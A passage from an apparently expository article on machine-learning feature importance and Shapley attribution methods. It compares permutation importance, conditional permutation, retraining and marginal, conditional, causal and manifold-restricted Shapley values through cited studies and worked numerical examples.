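Suppose that in the two-feature example the outcome is the common value of x₁ and x₂, so that the model makes no errors. After x₁ is shuffled, a quarter of the records are at (1, 0), where the outcome is 0 and the model returns a. Another quarter are at (0, 1), where the outcome is 1 and the model returns b. With squared error, the importance of x₁ is therefore [a² + (1 − b)²]/4. Shuffling x₂ instead gives it an importance of [(1 − a)² + b²]/4. For the four models in the table, the importances of x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 0; 0 and 0.5; 0.25 and 0.25; and 20.5 and 16. All of this importance comes from impossible records, since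 the models are right about the others.

A feature can even seem important when neither the outcome nor any real prediction depends on it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features that are always equal, an outcome unrelated to either, and the model x₁ − x₂, which is just the term added in the gradient example. The model returns 0 for every real record, but shuffling x₁ raises its squared error from 1 to 3, which gives x₁ an importance of 2.

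Partial dependence plots, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, show the direction of an effect as well as its size. To draw one, the analyst sets a feature to the same value in every record, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. For the model with a = 9 and b = 0, the average rises from 0 at x₁ = 0 to 5 at x₁ = 1, although the model's outputs on real records never exceed 1.

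In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), the pregnant man appears as a warning about both methods: measuring the importance of pregnancy in this way means asking the model about pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Hooker and Mentch wanted to know how much harm this does when the model comes from ordinary training and not from a mathematician's choice of a and b. They simulated data with ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an outcome that they defined themselves:

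y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise

The features were independent, except that x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. In repeated simulations with 2,000 observations each, Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

With no correlation, all three models ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and the neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear models kept the correct order. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, expected permutation importance is twice the squared coefficient times the spread of the feature, so it does not depend on correlation. The linear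 models extrapolated accurately because the true relationship in this simulation was also linear.

In one variant, x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8 and should have ranked below x₃, x₄ and x₅. Large samples removed the error when the correlation was weak, but the pair still ranked too high with 5,000 observations when it was strong.

### What a tree does in an empty corner

The forest's mistake is easiest to follow with only two features. Hooker and Mentch let y equal x₁ plus noise, so x₂ had no effect, but kept the correlation of 0.9 between the features. The training points then lie along the diagonal of a square, with almost none in the corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low.

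A decision tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts, for any point, the average outcome of the training points in the same rectangle. The point (0.9, 0.1) has no training points nearby, but its rectangle must contain some, so the rectangle must extend to the diagonal. It may extend up to the training points around (0.9, 0.9), in which case the tree correctly predicts about 0.9, or across to those around (0.1, 0.1), in which case it predicts about 0.1.

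Wide rectangles come from cuts on x₂. Training does little to prevent these cuts, because x₂ predicts the outcome almost as well as x₁ does on the training data, and forests usually consider only a random selection of features for each cut. Suppose a shuffle changes x₂ from 0.9 to 0.1 in a record with x₁ = 0.9. If three trees in ten have the wide rectangle, the forest's prediction drops from 0.9 to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and x₂ gets credit for an effect that doesn't exist. Hooker and Mentch show that almost any training point can share a rectangle with a point in the corner.

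This explains why a useless feature can appear important, but x₁ and x₂ both matter in the ten-feature simulation, and their importance scores are still too high. Hooker and Mentch add that a correlated pair carries a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on those features more often and fit the signal more closely near the edges.

A more recent simulation indicates the size of the error. In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 observations and an outcome of 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise. A third feature, x₂, had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. In a random forest, x₂ had a permutation importance of 0.152, much lower than the 6.67 for x₁ but much higher than the 0.00002 for x₄, which also had no effect and was uncorrelated with the other features. An analyst who keeps every feature with a clearly positive score would keep x₂.

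Neural networks err less regularly. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data like those in the two-feature example, and their predictions agreed near the diagonal but varied away from it. Errors in either direction count as importance, so this variation makes both features look more important. The neural network result depends on the details of training. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test with other software, the forest again inflated the importance of x₁ and x₂, but the neural network, which explained 99% of the variance, gave importances close to those for independent features.

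Because the scores scatter, those from a single network can be far off even when the average across networks is not. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, trained 100 networks on separate samples of 200 observations, with two nearly equal features that had nearly equal effects. All the networks were accurate. The scores, based on marginal Shapley values, averaged 0.301 and 0.328, which is about right. But in the most extreme case they were 0.689 and 0.005, so one of two almost interchangeable features seemed to have nearly all the effect. Drawing a new sample was enough to produce the contrast in the first pair of rows in the table of four models.

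### Remedies and the questions they answer

Every way of keeping impossible records out of an importance score has a drawback. Most require at least one more model, either of the outcome or of how the features depend on each other.

The simplest way to avoid such inputs is to retrain the model. The analyst deletes a feature, trains a new model on the remaining ones and measures how much accuracy falls. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. In a variant, the analyst shuffles the feature's values before training instead of deleting the feature, so that the new model has the same number of inputs. In both cases, each model makes predictions only for records like those it was trained on.

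In the two-feature example, the importance of x₁ is now 0, because a new model can use x₂ and make no errors. The importance of x₂ is also 0. Both scores are correct, but an analyst who deleted both features because of them would have nothing left to predict from. Hooker and Mentch therefore advise removing correlated features both separately and together, and *iLOCO* (2025) turns the comparison into a score: if two features have almost no importance separately but a lot together, each can substitute for the other.

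The scores are the same for all four models in the table because retraining only compares the original model's accuracy with another model's, regardless of how the original uses its inputs. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) distinguishes "predictive sensitivity", which shuffling measures, from "model necessity", which retraining measures. A hospital deciding whether to stop paying for a blood test needs to know about necessity, but a patient who wants to know why the existing model flagged her does not.

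A feature's measured importance can depend heavily on whether the model is retrained after the feature is shuffled. Hooker and Mentch trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked as important when they shuffled its values without retraining the forest, but as quite unimportant when they retrained the forest on the shuffled values. Other features, such as the "feels like" temperature, carry much of the same information.

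Conditional permutation keeps the original model but changes how values are shuffled. The analyst draws a feature's new value from records that resemble the current one in every other feature, rather than from the whole column, so a man's pregnancy status always stays "no". In Burk and colleagues' simulation, this lowered the importance of the useless x₂ to 0.0036, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

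But conditional permutation also lowers the scores of useful features. In the two-feature example, x₂ determines x₁, so the shuffle changes nothing and both features again get 0. For a linear model with standardised features, Zhu and Apley give the importance of a feature with coefficient β as 2β² under ordinary permutation and 2β²(1 − ρ²) under conditional permutation, where ρ is its correlation with one other feature. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional score is 19% of the ordinary one. A feature with a coefficient of 1 then scores 0.38 and ranks below an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5, which scores 0.5.

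Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect and consider it an acceptable drawback. Zhu and Apley call it "just as concerning" as extrapolation, because correlations in past data may not last. If a factory has always raised two settings together but could control them separately, its engineers need to know what each does by itself, and a score near zero would hide that. But measuring each setting's separate effect requires the model to make predictions for combinations the factory has never tried, so the engineers would do better to test some of those combinations than to trust any score.

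Ewald and colleagues think that analysts should decide, before computing anything, whether they want to know if a feature is informative about the outcome by itself or if it adds information that the other features lack. A doctor may want to know both which biomarkers are associated with a disease and which of them the clinic could stop measuring. No importance score can answer both questions. Conditional permutation addresses the second. The model x₁ − x₂ shows that ordinary permutation does not reliably address the first, though it appears to.

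Conditional permutation is also harder to carry out, because it requires estimating how each feature depends on all the others. According to *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), a good model of either the features or the outcome is enough to detect useless features, but guarantees about statistical error remain difficult to obtain. The method has also had limited software support. Burk and colleagues note that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, offers only ordinary permutation importance, and they knew of no general-purpose conditional version for R before their own.

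Borgonovo and colleagues propose three refinements. One builds on conditional model reliance, which predicts a feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors, and adds them back to the predictions. Because this can still produce values outside the data, they first convert each feature to a bell curve by rank, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert the results back, which keeps every value within the original column's range. Another refinement applies the same conversion but uses knockoffs, artificial columns that relate to the other features just as the original does but carry no further information about the outcome. They prove that both methods produce records that follow the distribution of the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the features, which roughly means that the converted features have a joint bell-curve distribution.

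The ten-feature simulation meets that condition, and both methods came close to the correct values for the linear model and the neural network, with more variation for the forest. Hooker and Mentch judged the rankings by the coefficients, so x₁ and x₂ should always tie with x₃, x₄ and x₅. Borgonovo and colleagues instead define the correct value as the conditional importance in the true model, which for x₁ and x₂ falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when the correlation rises to 0.9. Both features then rank below x₇, whose coefficient is half as large, and the linear model's unrestricted scores, which were right by the coefficients, become five times too high. The two groups used the same formula to produce the data but disagree about what a score should measure. Borgonovo and colleagues say theirs measures a feature's unique contribution.

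The housing data were a harder test for the new methods. In the linear regression with products of features, the share of land zoned for large plots had an unrestricted importance of about 220. The variance of house values is 84, so shuffling this one column made the predictions worse than replacing them all with the average house value would. The refined version of conditional model reliance reduced the score to 0.72, but knockoffs reduced it only to 54. The two should agree when the copula condition holds, so either the condition fails for these data or at least one estimate is poor. Not all of the drop from 220 can be attributed to extrapolation, because a restricted score would be lower for correlated features even if the model extrapolated perfectly.

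The remaining proposal builds on accumulated local effects (ALE), a method that Apley and Zhu developed in 2020 to replace partial dependence plots. ALE divides a feature's range into short intervals. For each record in an interval, it runs the model with the feature set to the lower end and then the upper end, keeping the other features unchanged. It averages the differences between the two predictions within each interval, then adds up the averages from left to right. Every comparison input is therefore close to a real record.

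Borgonovo and colleagues derive two scores from these small steps. The first averages the squared differences, and it came out far from their correct values in the ten-feature test. It also depends on the number of intervals, because shorter steps produce smaller differences. The second divides each difference by the length of the step, and it ranked x₁ and x₂ level with x₃, x₄ and x₅ despite the correlation. This ranking matches the coefficients but not the features' unique contributions. The second score measures how strongly the model responds to small changes in a feature near the records it receives, whether or not other features carry the same information.

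Zhu and Apley prefer to measure that response. Their own score joins the small steps into paths through neighbouring records, and it was the most stable in their tests. They trained a neural network, a boosted tree model and a random forest on 10,000 observations in which x₂ and x₃ had a correlation of 0.9 and x₂ mattered more than x₃. All three models were equally accurate. Ordinary permutation importance ranked x₃ above x₂ for the random forest, but not for the other two models. The path-based score ranked x₂ higher for all three.

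Even short steps work only if the data have some scatter. If x₁ and x₂ are exactly equal, every step in x₁ alone leaves the line, and the ALE curve of x₁ for the model (x₁ + x₂)/2 + λ(x₁ − x₂) has a slope of 0.5 + λ, the same arbitrary number as in the gradient. In Zhu and Apley's test with 100 networks, the features strayed from the line by about 0.05, so the networks had some data off the line to learn from. The two features' true scores are nearly the same, and their most uneven pair of ALE scores was 0.202 and 0.379, much better than 0.689 and 0.005.

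## Filling in missing features with realistic values

Conditional permutation keeps impossible records out of an importance score by drawing a feature's new value from similar records. Conditional Shapley values do the same when explaining a single prediction. To leave some features out, the method averages the model's output over people with the same values for the remaining features, so it never runs the model on an impossible record, such as one for a pregnant man.

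Aas and colleagues argued for this approach in 2019, saying that v(S) should be the best guess of the model's prediction for a person, given only the features in S. Under squared error, the best guess is the conditional average. Kernel SHAP assumes that features are independent, which is rarely true of real data, and they warn that when features are dependent, its explanations can be very wrong even for a linear model. By "wrong" they mean far from the conditional values, so the warning will persuade only someone who already accepts the conditional definition.

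The example with two features that are always equal shows why the definition is attractive. For the person at (1, 1), knowing either feature reveals the other, so whichever is added first raises v from 1/2 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 1/4. The calculation doesn't use the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which can change the marginal values by any amount.

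Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generalise this in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. If a few underlying factors generate many features, the features satisfy equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 0, and each equation yields further formulas that give the same outputs on the data. Conditional Shapley values are the same for all of these formulas.

Frye and colleagues also tested the two rules on a problem with a known answer. They generated 10,000 records of 20 features. In 99% of the records, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, separated the two groups perfectly. An outlier is unusual because its first five features disagree with the other fifteen, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct only if those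 five had the five largest Shapley values. Marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was more, while conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

The marginal rule fails here because it creates its own outliers. Suppose the known features are ten readings near 0, and the method fills in the other ten from a random record. Half the time, those ten are near 1. The resulting input, with ten readings near 0 and ten near 1, is more unusual than any real outlier, and the detector's output for it is used to calculate the explanation.

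If a model's predicted probabilities are correct, v(S) is the probability of the outcome given the features in S, and a feature gets credit for helping to predict the outcome. In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD, based on their use of ten other drugs. They then trained another 1,024 forests, one for each set of features, and credited each drug with its average contribution to accuracy. The conditional values of the original forest, averaged over people, agreed with these credits. A conditional attribution therefore describes the data as well as the model, which is what its critics object to.

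### The case for ignoring the known features

Janzing and colleagues assume that an input the function ignores should get no credit. The conditional rule violates this assumption. For example, when f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two features are always equal, the rule gives the unused x₂ a credit of 1/4 at (1, 1) and −1/4 at (0, 0).

This is consistent with Shapley's condition that a player who never makes a difference gets nothing, because the condition applies to the game v and not to the model f. In the conditional game x₂ does make a difference, since learning x₂ reveals x₁. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that people care about whether the model depends on the feature.

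Their next premise is that an attribution is a causal claim about how far each input is responsible for the output. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Real features such as age, income and credit history may affect one another in complicated ways, but the entered numbers simply cause the program's output, so explaining it requires no further causal knowledge.

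The third premise, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, is that setting a variable to a value can have different implications for other variables than observing it at that value. People carrying umbrellas have wet shoes more often than other people, but handing out umbrellas on a dry day doesn't make anyone's shoes wet. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x, to distinguish it from observing that X = x.

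Finally, setting some inputs of a program leaves the others alone. Typing a different age into a loan form does not change the number in the box for credit history. The absent features should therefore keep their usual distribution, whatever the values of the known ones:

E[ f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ] = E[ f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) ]

The right side is the marginal value function. By this argument, SHAP's independence assumption gave the correct rule by accident, and attempts to improve on it, such as that of Aas and colleagues, made it worse.

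The last two premises are hard to dispute. The argument depends most on the second, because someone who wants to know what a feature reveals about the prediction isn't asking what happens when that input is set to a given value. Even if a reader accepts all four premises, the argument only tells them which inputs to run the model on and doesn't make the outputs there any more meaningful. Frye and colleagues call the marginal rule an uncontrolled way to study a formula, since it mixes real records at random and a neural network may behave erratically on the mixtures.

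The numerical evidence from Janzing and colleagues does little to settle the matter. They used linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone motion data, and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The marginal values were bound to come closer to this standard than the conditional ones, and did, because for a linear model the standard is the marginal Shapley value.

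Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, takes the causal objection further. For the model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the conditional value of x₁ is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model ignores x₁ (β₁ = 0), the conditional rule still gives it an attribution of ρβ₂x₁/2. Rozenfeld shows that with two features, the conditional value is the average of the values under two causal assumptions, that x₁ affects x₂ and that x₂ affects x₁. The data may support neither, for instance when a third factor drives both features. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation and is fundamentally flawed, whereas the marginal rule's reliance on unfamiliar inputs is a practical problem that analysts can often partly fix.

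The algebra is right, but it reveals a flaw only if the reader takes a conditional value as a causal claim, which they don't have to do. The optimism about the marginal rule is also doubtful for impossible feature combinations, such as a pregnant man, because no amount of data will show what a model should return for them.

### Features that carry information the model doesn't read

The 1/4 for an unused feature looks less like a mistake when the feature is a person's sex. A lender can delete sex from its model and still treat men and women differently if other features reveal it. Frye and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a formula recovers sex exactly from the other features. Substituting that formula for sex in the model produces a new model that doesn't take sex as an input but makes the same decision about every real applicant. The marginal value for sex is then 0, while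 the conditional value is unchanged.

Frye and colleagues tried a milder version on census records of about 49,000 Americans. A neural network used 13 features, including sex, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the entry for sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for over 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. The marginal value for sex, averaged over people, dropped to zero, but the conditional values for the two networks were similar.

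*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, by Chen and colleagues, gives an example in which nothing is concealed. They used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model of the risk of dying within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to be explained, the conditional rule gave it credit because it is correlated with features the model does use. They suggest using this to detect bias, and add that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies.

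An auditor shouldn't treat a conditional credit for a protected feature as proof that the model treats groups differently. In the earlier blood pressure model, the young patient with the disease has a conditional value of 0.25 for age, even though the model's average output is 0.5 for both young and old patients. The group difference is only one term in the Shapley sum, v({age}) − v(∅), and it is 0 here. An auditor can calculate it by averaging the model's outputs for each group, without computing the rest of the sum.

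Conditional credit also depends on which features the analyst lists. If x₁ has one exact copy, each gets 1/4. With two copies, whichever of the three is added first still gets 1/2, so each averages 1/6. An analyst could make an influential feature look minor by adding columns the model never uses. Chen and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they added body mass index to the list and the other features' importance fell.

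### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues think neither rule is right in general. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to know how a particular model works, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit someone using the model to learn about the world. They offer one experiment for each purpose.

The first uses loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, once using the marginal version and once using the conditional. They then set the highest-ranked features to their average values one at a time, up to ten, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. (Log odds are a rescaled probability, which logistic regression calculates as a weighted sum of the features.) The log odds fell much further with the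 marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

That result follows from the design, because moving a feature to its average in a weighted sum changes the total by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value. The experiment illustrates a weakness of conditional values, which can rank a feature highly even though changing it does nothing to the output. But applicants can't generally move their features to the average, so the experiment doesn't show that the marginal ranking would help them get a loan.

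For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise, then tried to recover those genes from a Lasso regression model of the response. Lasso sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only one of several correlated genes. Both rules did better than a random ranking, and at every position in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes up to that point than the marginal one.

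This result is more informative because the true genes were fixed independently of either rule. When the Lasso keeps the wrong member of a correlated group, the causal gene has a coefficient of zero and a marginal value of zero. The conditional rule gives that gene a share of the credit, but it also gives a share to correlated genes that have no effect. That drawback is reasonable when a laboratory is choosing which genes to test next, but not when the values are used to claim which gene matters.

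The laboratory could also have kept the marginal rule and changed the model. An Elastic Net, a relative of the Lasso that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, recovered about as many genes with marginal values as the Lasso did with conditional ones. Fitting it took seconds on a laptop, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation. Anyone free to choose the model can therefore train it to share credit among correlated features, but an auditor who has to explain somebody else's model doesn't have that option.

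Marginal values are "true to the model" only if "the model" means the whole formula, including its outputs for people who don't exist. Conditional values reflect how the formula behaves on the data. Judging by that behaviour, a regulator might reasonably count the four models in the earlier table as one.

### Changes in the world

Neither rule describes what happens when a real feature changes and other features respond. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a value function for this:

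v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ]

Heskes and colleagues' formula looks the same as the left side of Janzing and colleagues' equation, but its do() changes the feature in the world rather than the number entered into the model. If season affects temperature, setting the season to winter lowers the temperature, and the average must account for that drop. Heskes and colleagues call their values "causal" because Janzing and colleagues' values were already called "interventional".

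Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores season. They compare two days at 13°C, one in winter and one in autumn. Suppose the model adds 100 rentals per degree, and the average temperature is 11°C over the year, 3°C in winter and 14°C in autumn. The model then predicts 200 rentals above average for both days. Knowing only that it is winter lowers the expected prediction by 800, and knowing only that it is autumn raises it by 300.

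| Rule | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +200 | 0 | +200 |
| Causal, average of both orders | −400 | +600 | +150 | +50 |
| Causal, season always first | −800 | +1,000 | +300 | −100 |

The marginal explanations are identical, but the causal ones differ because 13°C is warm for winter and slightly cool for autumn. Heskes and colleagues argue that the causal explanations are closer to how people explain things, because people compare an event with what would have been normal in the circumstances. Marginal values include only direct effects, so they assign zero to a root cause that acts entirely through other features, as a genetic marker might.

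In this example the conditional rule gives the same result as the middle row, because season causes temperature. The two rules differ when the causation runs the other way. Suppose a model predicts hotel occupancy from season and ignores temperature. The conditional rule gives temperature some credit because temperature indicates the season. The causal rule gives it none, because warming the town would not change the season.

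The data alone can't show which case applies. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal structures that produce the same distribution of features but require different explanations, so the analyst has to supply causal knowledge, though partial knowledge can be enough. Putting causes first, as in the last row, has another drawback. In one of their examples, two features each receive a credit of 1/4 until the analyst declares that one precedes the other. The credits then become 0 and 1/2, even though the declared causal link has zero strength. The values also explain only the model's prediction, not whether more people would actually rent bicycles.

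### Two compromises

Frye and colleagues' guarantee covers models that agree on every record that can occur. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, point out that models may agree on common records and differ on rare ones, which ordinary testing would hardly notice. They call a value function robust if there is a constant T such that, whenever

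|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| · p(x) ≤ ε for every x,

the values v(S) for the two models differ by at most Tε. Here p(x) is the probability density of the record x, so the models may differ a lot where records are rare.

Conditional values also fail this test, as marginal ones do. Suppose one applicant in a million is a 19-year-old with a mortgage, and two models differ by 1 for such applicants and agree on everyone else. The difference times the probability of such an applicant is one millionth. But when age and mortgage are both known, the conditional average includes only these applicants, so v differs by 1. With many features, most people have some rare combination of values.

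Yeh and colleagues propose a value function that multiplies each output by the density of the input:

v(S) = f(xₛ, x′₋ₛ) · p(xₛ, x′₋ₛ)

They call the result Joint Baseline Shapley. As in the fixed-baseline rule, absent features take their values from a reference input x′, but the model's output for an impossible input now counts as zero. They prove that this is the only value function that satisfies a list of conditions, including the robustness test.

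Yeh and colleagues tried it on census data with a network that they had biased by sex. Further training reversed the effect of sex for unrealistic inputs, while over 99% of predictions on test records stayed the same. The marginal value for sex turned negative. Conditional values fell by more than half, and the Joint Baseline values fell only slightly. The evidence against conditional values is weaker than these results suggest, because Yeh and colleagues had to estimate them. For one of the two estimates, they altered the auxiliary network used for estimation and left the biased model alone. This shows that the estimator is vulnerable, but it is little evidence about the conditional value itself.

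A more basic problem with Joint Baseline Shapley is that its attributions add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), not to the difference between two predictions. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ and x₂ are independent with standard normal distributions and the model is f(x) = exp(x₁²/2). The density p(x) is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2) · exp(−x₂²/2), so x₁ cancels out of f(x)p(x). As a result, x₁ gets no credit even though it is the only feature the model uses, and any credit goes to x₂.

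Yeh and colleagues' test on photographs fits this criticism. They deleted the pixels with the highest attributions first and measured how quickly the score fell, using the area under the curve (smaller is better). When the score was the model's output times density, Joint Baseline Shapley had the smallest area, 0.207 against 0.27 for fixed-baseline values. When the score was the output alone, the fixed-baseline values did better, with 0.504 against 0.549.

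Blöbaum and Minorics had argued for the marginal rule with Janzing. With Taufiq, they keep the marginal rule but discard unrealistic inputs. The analyst chooses a set Z of acceptable inputs, for example all those whose density exceeds some threshold. Where setting one input leaves the others alone, the value function is

v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) | (xₛ, X₋ₛ) ∈ Z ]

In practice, this means filling in missing features with values from random records, dropping every combination outside Z, and averaging the model's outputs over the rest. Changing the model's outputs outside Z then has no effect on the attribution.

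The differences between the rules are easiest to see for the model f = x₁ and the person at (1, 1). The table shows how much credit each rule gives the unused feature x₂, first when the two features are always equal and then when they differ in 10% of records, split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second case, Z contains all four combinations, and the Joint Baseline reference is (0, 0).

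| Rule | Features always equal | Features differ in 10% of records |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Joint Baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Manifold-restricted | 0.25 | 0 |

The manifold-restricted value matches the conditional value when the mixed combinations are impossible and the marginal value when they are uncommon but possible. Its advantage over the conditional rule therefore depends on having some data off the diagonal. It also depends on the threshold used for Z. If the analyst set it high enough to exclude the 10%, the credit to x₂ would return to 0.25.

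Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which they describe as a loss of causal accuracy. They simulated two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model whose output was x₁, then checked how often each rule ranked the unused x₂ as the top feature across 500 records. Unrestricted interventional values never ranked x₂ first. Manifold-restricted values did so for 4% of records, a version of Joint Baseline Shapley with random baselines for about 20%, and conditional values for more than 30%. They then added 5x₂ to the model's output outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. The unrestricted values now ranked x₂ first for more than half of the records, and the manifold-restricted values for about 10%, the lowest share of the four.

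They got a similar result with criminal justice records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, using a classifier that relied only on race for realistic inputs and on two irrelevant columns for all others. The manifold-restricted values ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. The other rules ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. This was a favourable test, since the classifier's behaviour changed exactly at the edge of Z. An analyst who has to guess where a model's behaviour changes would probably get worse results.

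### Estimating conditional values

Conditional averages are hard to compute because few other records, and often none, match a person on several features at once. If no other record shares any value with the person, conditioning on any feature leaves only the person's own record. Every non-empty set of features then has the value f(x), so the first feature added gets all the credit. Averaging over all orderings gives each feature an equal share, regardless of the model.

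Aas and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a convenient shape for the distribution, such as a multivariate bell curve, or by giving more weight to records that nearly match. Frye and colleagues introduced two methods for larger problems. In one, a generative network learns to fill in missing features with realistic values, and the analyst runs the model on the completed records. In the other, a surrogate network receives only the features in S, with the rest masked, and learns to predict the model's output directly. The surrogate works because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest squared error.

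The same fact lets us score an estimate of v(S) by its average squared gap from f(x). The score can't reach zero because partial information doesn't determine the output. On the drug data, Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible score, which was 0.0436. The surrogate scored 0.0441, the generative network 0.0536 and marginal filling 0.0634. The surrogate was also more stable and needed about a tenth as many runs of the model, but each new model requires a new surrogate. Yeh and colleagues warn that a surrogate flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly would reproduce the equal shares described above, so its accuracy depends on limiting that flexibility.

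The most accurate regressions use a separate model for each set of features, and training a large neural network for every set used to take too long. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It can make predictions for a new table immediately. On measurements of abalone, a type of shellfish, with eight features, TabPFN scored 1.142 (lower is better), compared with 1.180 for the best earlier method and 9.144 for marginal filling. The time fell from about 12 hours to 4 minutes, though on different hardware.

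TabPFN did less well when the model to be explained was made of decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. Olsen and Christensen call it slightly worse than tree-based regressions here. That description is fair for census data with 14 features, where TabPFN took three days and the tree-based method took 35. But for a random forest trained on wine data, the TabPFN scores ranged from 0.129 to 0.145, where lower is better. Marginal filling also scored 0.145 and regressions with random forests scored 0.071, so TabPFN achieved little of the improvement that conditioning is supposed to bring.

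Even with better estimates, an analyst doesn't know how much a value would change with another sample. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides confidence intervals for a feature's conditional importance across the whole dataset, defined as its Shapley share of the reduction in squared error when features become known. In simulations with 500 records and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% and 68% for those two features, and more data did not improve it. Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the group when features are so closely related.

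In one of the simulations, the model was 2x₁ + x₃, so it did not use x₂, which had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true conditional importance of x₂ is 1.28 and its true marginal importance is 0. In 60 repetitions, the conditional method found x₂ significant every time and the marginal method 5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Each method gave the correct result for the quantity it was designed to measure, so they would still disagree with unlimited data. Gnasso concludes that the two methods estimate different quantities and that neither is always preferable.

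Most users get the marginal rule without choosing it. Kernel SHAP uses it, and according to Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, use it by default. TreeSHAP can instead follow the paths that training records take through the trees. Frye and colleagues found on the drug data that this option's values roughly tracked the marginal ones, with extra credit for the most predictive feature, so it is no substitute for the conditional rule. Analysts who want conditional values can use shapr, the package Aas and colleagues released with their paper.

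## Why an attribution may not say what to change

An attribution can be exact, and use only realistic comparison inputs, and still suggest the wrong change. Take a model with a single feature,

f(x) = x²

and data spread evenly between −1 and 1. With no other features to fill in, the marginal and conditional rules coincide, and every comparison input is an ordinary value from the data. The average output is 1/3, so the Shapley value at x = 0.1 is

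φ = 0.1² − 1/3 = 0.010 − 0.333 = −0.323

Someone whose x is 0.1 and who wants a higher output could raise x to 0.2, which would raise the output from 0.01 to 0.04. Lowering x to 0 would reduce the output to its minimum, even though the negative attribution suggests lowering x, especially since 0.1 is slightly above the average value of 0.

The attribution is correct. The output is 0.323 below average, and x is the only feature that could account for the difference. But the attribution compares the person with the rest of the population, and someone who wants to know what to change needs to compare their own output before and after the change. The attribution also depends on who else is in the data. If the data ran from −0.15 to 0.15, the average output would be 0.0075 and the attribution would be +0.0025, though raising x would still have the same effect on the output.

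Positive attributions can mislead in the same way. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and an attribution of 2. That is the highest output the model can give, so increasing x would lower it, though a reader might take the positive attribution as a reason to increase x.

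### The impossibility theorem

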